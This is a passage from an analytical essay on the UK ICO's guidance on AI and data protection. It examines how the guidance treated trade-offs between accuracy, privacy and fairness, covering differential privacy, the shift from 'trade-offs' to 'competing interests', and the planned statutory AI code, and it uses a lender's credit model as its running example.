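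C misses the accuracy floor by one point, so a manager who sees the graph first might lower the floor to 91%. The lender can guard against this by recording its floors before it tests the designs. It also needs to test them on enough past applicants. With 1,000, the margin of error on C's 91% is about 1.8 points either way, so C's true accuracy could be above the floor. With 10,000, the margin is about 0.6 points, and C's true accuracy is almost certainly below the floor.

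### What the privacy score can support

The ICO did not examine how much weight a rough privacy score can bear. The analysis here is therefore separate from its guidance. If the lender's score only ranks the designs from least to most private, then any other numbers in the same order are equally valid. The lender could replace the scores of 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9 for A, E, C, D and B with 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10. The cost of each extra point of privacy then changes:

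| Move | Accuracy lost | Cost per privacy point, original scores | Cost per privacy point, new scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 3 points | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| C to D | 6 points | 3 | 1 |
| D to B | 15 points | 15 | 15 |

On the original scores, the same gain in privacy means giving up four times as much between C and D as between A and C. On the new scores, it means giving up less between C and D than between A and C. The designs haven't changed, so the slope of the curve is meaningful only if the gaps between scores are. A manager who chose C because the curve bends there would be relying on how the designs happened to be scored.

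C is still better than E, because it is still more accurate and more private. The floors also still work. A privacy floor of 5 meant "at least as private as E", and the same four designs pass if the lender moves it to 2 on the new scale. The lender can therefore use a rough score to discard inferior designs and apply minimum standards, but not to calculate how much accuracy it should give up for more privacy.

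Even these uses depend on people agreeing about the ranking. Suppose C uses ten details about each applicant, including one about health, while E uses thirty routine financial details. Someone who cares most about the amount of data will rank C as more private, but someone who cares most about sensitivity may prefer E. A graph with two axes also leaves out every other aim. E might be the only design the lender can explain to applicants, which could be a good reason to keep it.

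### Constrained optimisation and differential privacy

The ICO also described mathematical techniques for finding the best balance. In *constrained optimisation*, an organisation sets a limit for one aim and does as well as possible on another within it. If the lender wants the most accurate design with a privacy score of at least 5, the answer is C, but if it raises the minimum to 7, the answer is D. Engineers can apply the same idea while training a model, for example by making it as accurate as possible while limiting a mathematical measure of discrimination. The lender still has to choose the limit and defend it. The ICO said in the draft that a technical specialist should assess whether such methods would work in a given case.

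*Differential privacy* limits how much the outputs of an analysis can reveal about any one person. It works by adding carefully measured randomness. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one includes a certain person's record and the other does not. A randomised method *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*],

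and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. When it is small, the outputs are almost equally likely with or without that person, so an observer can learn little about them in particular.

Suppose the lender publishes how many of its customers in a town defaulted last year. One person can change that count by at most 1, and the usual method adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the published figure is off by 10 on average, which is 25% of a true count of 40 but only 0.25% of a true count of 4,000. No result is then more than about 1.1 times as likely with a given customer's record as without it. If the lender raises ε to 1, the average error falls to 1, but some results may be up to 2.7 times as likely. The lender can state this trade-off between privacy and accuracy exactly, which it could not do with a score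 out of ten.

The ICO warned that the measurement is still incomplete, because differential privacy may capture the likelihood of someone being identified from a dataset "but not the sensitivity of that identification". Strictly, ε limits one person's influence on the outputs rather than the chance of identifying them, but it doesn't measure sensitivity either. The same ε could apply to a list of library members and a list of patients in treatment for addiction, although exposure would hurt the patients far more. A mathematical measure of discrimination is similarly narrow, since it covers only the definition of fairness the engineer has chosen.

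For this reason, Binns and Gallo had advised that organisations "always" supplement such methods with a more holistic approach. The ICO repeated this advice in the draft and added that organisations must still assess and justify trade-offs they can't quantify.

### Why the ICO removed the worked example

Several respondents to the consultation questioned how practical the mathematical solutions would be in a real organisation. The ICO agreed that the solutions "were not as helpful as we initially thought". It removed the worked example to avoid confusion and kept a short discussion of mathematical approaches, noting that these can be difficult to put into practice. Respondents also objected that differential privacy was not mature enough for real use, and the ICO added a caution that it may not suit every organisation.

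Kazim and Koshiyama, who broadly welcomed the draft, had also found the worked example unclear. They thought the numbers on the axes could be hard to calculate and the ICO could have described the charts in more detail. They also wanted to know how an organisation could assess a trade-off, or keep a system within set limits, without mathematics or engineering. The ICO's solution was to reduce the explanation, although they had asked for more.

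The ICO's decision to cut the graph is odd, because it needed less mathematics than anything else in that part of the draft. An organisation could have used it to discard inferior designs and apply minimum standards without an exact privacy score. Constrained optimisation and differential privacy are harder to use, yet the ICO kept both. Readers don't seem to have found the draft too detailed either. In the survey, 20 respondents called the chapter that included trade-offs too vague, 22 thought it was about right and six called it too detailed. The chapter also covered DPIAs and the roles of controllers and processors, so some of those complaints may not have been about trade-offs.

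The final guidance omits the graph but keeps a general instruction from the draft. Where an organisation can't quantify a trade-off precisely, it should assess the context, and document and justify its assumptions about how much each requirement matters. The ICO gives no example of such an assessment.

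## Why the ICO replaced "trade-offs" with "competing interests"

When the ICO summarised the consultation responses, it called "trade-offs" misleading and adopted "competing interests" instead. It worried that the old term could suggest an organisation may give up one legal duty in exchange for another. However, the ICO still used "trade-offs" in the final guidance, and most of its practical advice stayed the same.

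### How the wording changed

The introduction to the July 2019 post describes "trade-offs between data protection principles". Binns and Gallo wrote that AI systems "must satisfy" those principles, so they weren't inviting anyone to break the law. But they also told organisations to balance "competing requirements", without explaining what happens to a requirement that is given less weight.

Nor did all five of their pairs set one principle against another. Statistical accuracy is not the accuracy principle, and a company's wish to protect its trade secrets is not a data protection duty at all. In the draft guidance, the ICO wrote more loosely of conflicting "values and interests", and it kept that phrase in the final version:

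| Text | What pulls in different directions | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 post | "data protection principles and requirements" | Balance "competing requirements" |
| Draft guidance | "values and interests" | Balance them while still meeting its legal obligations |
| Final guidance, current text | "values and interests" | Assess them as part of working out how to meet its legal obligations |

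The draft guidance was inconsistent, though. The ICO warned that compliance cannot be "traded away", but it also told organisations to be ready to halt a system if they could not achieve "an appropriate trade-off between two or multiple data protection requirements". Read literally, that let a lender collect slightly too much data if it considered this an appropriate trade-off for fairer decisions. In the final guidance, the ICO tells organisations to be ready to halt if they can't find a balance that "ensures compliance with data protection requirements". This is the most important change in the wording because it makes compliance the test for going ahead.

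The ICO did not list any complaint about the term "trade-offs" among the main themes of the consultation. Several respondents had asked for more trade-offs of the kind compliance staff are likely to face. The ICO said it made the change because its own thinking had "developed".

### The ICO's argument

The ICO's reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An organisation must meet all its data protection duties, whatever it might gain by neglecting one.
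2. The term "trade-off" could imply that an organisation may trade away one duty for another.
3. The term is therefore misleading in a data protection context.

The first premise is sound. If a lender can't make a planned system comply with every duty, it can decide not to use the system. Stopping the system helps less once the lender has used it to make decisions. Someone refused a loan by a fully automated system has a right to meaningful information about the logic involved, and switching off the system doesn't remove that right. The lender must then find an explanation that doesn't expose anyone else's data.

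The second premise is weaker, because an organisation can make a trade-off without breaking a rule. A lender that accepts more false alarms to catch more defaulters is making a trade-off, but it may meet every duty at either setting. The ICO itself writes of "the trade-off between false positives and false negatives" in its advice on who counts as a controller. Its draft graph also showed organisations how to set minimum standards and choose only among designs that met them.

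The ICO claimed only that the term "trade-offs" *could* mislead, and its own sentence about halting a system shows how. It had good reason to stop writing about trade-offs between legal requirements, but less reason to avoid the word altogether.

### Weighing interests within a legal duty

Some duties also complicate the argument because an organisation can't apply them without weighing one interest against another. Data minimisation allows only necessary data. In its March 2023 update, the ICO explains that processing is necessary when there is "no reasonable and less intrusive way of achieving the same purpose". Whether an alternative is reasonable can depend on how well it works. The fairness principle forbids "unjustified adverse effects", so the lender has to consider what would justify a harm. If the lender relies on its legitimate interests as the legal basis for using the data, it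 must also weigh them against the applicants' rights and interests.

In the earlier example, monthly totals of applicants' bank transactions prevented 15 errors per 1,000 applicants, and the full transaction records prevented only five more. The lender could reasonably conclude that it needs the totals but not the individual transactions. It would then be working out how much data the duty of data minimisation allows, rather than giving up data minimisation for accuracy.

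However, the answer depends partly on how much those errors matter. If each error could lead to somebody losing their home, the lender would have a stronger case for using more data than if each one only delayed a store card. "Trade-off" fairly describes this reasoning, even though the lender must meet the duty in full whatever it decides.

Two choices about the same women's data show the limits more clearly. The first is the lender's earlier decision to add records of female borrowers. The ICO tells organisations to balance their efforts to reduce bias with data minimisation, and says that extra data is likely to be appropriate if it is "genuinely useful to protect minorities". The same reasoning applies to women who are under-represented in the lender's records. If a trial shows that the extra records make the model fairer to women, the lender has good evidence that it needs them and can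 defend adding them within the law, though it still has to meet its other duties.

If the lender also keeps those women's browsing histories in case a future model can use them, it breaks the law. The ICO says an organisation "must not" process more data than it needs just because the data may become useful one day. The lender can't offset the breach with its fairer credit model, because the browsing histories contributed nothing to that model.

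Some duties leave even less room for weighing. An organisation must meet a specific legal condition before using *special category data*, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin. The ICO gives the example of an employer that wants to know whether its CV-scoring tool discriminates by religion. The employer may collect data on the religious beliefs of a sample of applicants under a condition that covers monitoring equality of opportunity. But that condition excludes decisions about particular people, so the employer would need a different one to feed each applicant's religion into the tool when deciding whom to shortlist. The word "trade-off" could mislead here, because making the shortlist fairer doesn't remove the need for a legal condition.

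### What the change meant in practice

The new term didn't give organisations any new duties, because their duties come from legislation, which the ICO can interpret but not change. The ICO also kept the steps for reaching a decision and the list of what to record, with the small changes described earlier.

The ICO still uses the old term. The current guidance's section on the subject has "competing interests" in its title, but the text uses "trade-off" or "trade-offs" more than 20 times and never repeats the new phrase. The ICO's advice on DPIAs, in the same chapter, also refers to trade-offs "between statistical accuracy and data minimisation". Since data minimisation is a legal duty, this is close to the usage the ICO had called misleading. The ICO may have kept the word because engineers, who are among the guidance's readers, use it all the time.

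The main message did reach lawyers. In August 2020 the Society for Computers and Law published a summary, *ICO launches guidance for data protection and AI*, which said that organisations must always comply with the fundamental principles and cannot "trade" this requirement away.

The distinction may help an organisation most when it writes its DPIA. If the lender writes, "We gave up some data minimisation for 1.5 points of accuracy," it sounds like an admission that it broke the law. It could instead describe the same decision as, "Without monthly totals, the model makes 15 more errors per 1,000 applicants. Individual transactions would prevent only five more, so we do not collect them." This version shows why the lender thinks the data is necessary, and an auditor can check the figures.

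"Competing interests" has its own drawback, because it suggests a conflict between an organisation and the public, as when a lender weighs its legitimate interests against the rights of applicants. But many of the conflicts Binns and Gallo described are between two things the same person wants. A loan applicant may want the lender to know little about her and also to judge her accurately. Other conflicts are between groups of applicants, and the lender has no direct stake in which group does better.

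### Where the separate discussions went

The draft guidance had a short discussion of each conflict. The ICO removed these from the chapter on governance and, where it thought appropriate, moved them to the parts of its guidance that cover the relevant duties. The section on competing interests now directs readers to them:

| Conflict | Where to find it now |
|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy and using less personal data | The discussion of data minimisation |
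| Statistical accuracy and avoiding discrimination | The discussion of technical ways to reduce discrimination |
| Explainability and statistical accuracy, security or commercial secrecy | *Explaining decisions made with AI*, the ICO's guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, and a passage on security risks that explanations can make worse |

The ICO moved the discussion of discrimination almost word for word, including the credit example and the choice between collecting more data about a minority and protecting that group's privacy.

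This arrangement helps someone who already knows which duty they are dealing with. An engineer deciding how many details to collect will find the conflict with accuracy discussed beside the rules on data minimisation. But a small firm that doesn't know what to look for has to follow the links through several chapters and a separate guidance document. It could miss that one decision, such as collecting more records of women, affects accuracy, fairness and privacy together.

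The ICO did add one kind of conflict that respondents had raised, which arises when an organisation also has duties under other laws. A lender, for example, must consider equality law and the Financial Conduct Authority's expectation that it treat customers fairly. The ICO says that if an organisation needs to process data in a certain way to meet such obligations, "data protection does not prevent you from doing so". An organisation that has to test its system for compliance may be able to rely on that legal obligation as its basis for using the data. It can do so only for the testing, and it must be able to identify the obligation.

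### Fairness and trade-offs after March 2023

The ICO updated the guidance in March 2023 after companies asked it to clarify what fairness required. It listed "evaluating fairness and inherent trade-offs" among the new material, using the old term again less than three years after calling it misleading.

The update separates the fairness principle from *algorithmic fairness*, the mathematical study of how a model treats different groups. The definitions of fairness that Binns and Gallo described in June 2019, such as outcome parity, belong to algorithmic fairness. These measures can show that a recruitment tool shortlists far more women than men, but they don't cover the terms of the job or whether the candidates are suitable. The fairness principle also covers the balance between an organisation's interests and those of the people it makes decisions about, so a lender can't meet it just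 by equalising error rates.

The ICO also warns that protecting one group may conflict with protecting another. Suppose a correction to the lender's model reduces wrongful refusals of women from 12 to 9 per 100, but raises wrongful refusals of applicants over 60 from 8 to 11. The lender has to document and justify its choice. The ICO wants data scientists to point out such effects, which managers may not notice, and wants senior managers to approve the approach. The lender should also set a limit for how far results may drift before it stops using the system. These steps make the lender accountable for its choice, but they don't determine which group should have priority.

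The conflicts the ICO added in its audit toolkit, such as accuracy against speed and human involvement against automation, mix business aims with legal safeguards. A lender usually wants speed for its own benefit, so it can accept a slower system. It has less freedom to reduce human involvement, because people have legal rights to challenge some automated decisions and have a person review them. The toolkit sets out much the same documentation for each conflict, so a careful lender would also note which of the competing aims the law protects.

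### The statutory code

The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, changed the rules on automated decisions and allowed ministers to require new codes of practice. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 use that power to require the regulator to prepare a code on personal data in AI and automated decision-making, including how to handle children's data. That duty now belongs to the Information Commission, because the Act transferred the Information Commissioner's functions to it, as the ICO's *The Information Commission* (2025) explains.

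The regulations don't place new duties on businesses, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026). The firm expects the code to have more legal weight than the existing guidance, since courts would have to take it into account in relevant cases and the regulator would have to consider it in enforcement. Organisations could still comply in other ways. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026) reports that the minister Ian Murray, in a letter to a parliamentary committee, described the code as non-binding guidance and left its content largely to the regulator.

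No draft of the code appears to have come out by early December 2026. The contents page of Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) still lists an article on what to expect from the code, and Arnold & Porter did not expect it to take effect until 2027. It is too early to know whether the code will cover competing interests, or which term it will use.

Rijo reports that the ICO's October call for evidence on AI agents, which will inform the code, builds on the guidance on AI and data protection and *Explaining decisions made with AI*. Together, these two documents contain the ICO's advice on conflicting aims. The call's six themes include fairness, transparency and security, but none is about trade-offs as such. According to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice*, the ICO has also planned guidance on buying AI tools, which could help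 buyers assess a supplier's choices.

From 31 March to 29 May, the ICO (2026) also consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions, which affects the conflict between automation and human involvement. Arnold & Porter report that, under the draft, human involvement counts as meaningful only if someone actively reviews a decision before it takes effect. A lender that wants faster decisions could not have an employee approve every refusal unread and count this as meaningful involvement. Organisations may not realise they have chosen automation over human involvement. The ICO's research on recruitment found that many employers using automated tools were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement, and that several didn't know or didn't acknowledge it.

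Wording will matter more in a statutory code than it did in the guidance. If the code describes a "trade-off" between accuracy and data minimisation, a company accused of collecting too much data could cite that phrase in court. The regulator could prevent this by stating, wherever it uses such a phrase, that the company must still meet the duty in full.
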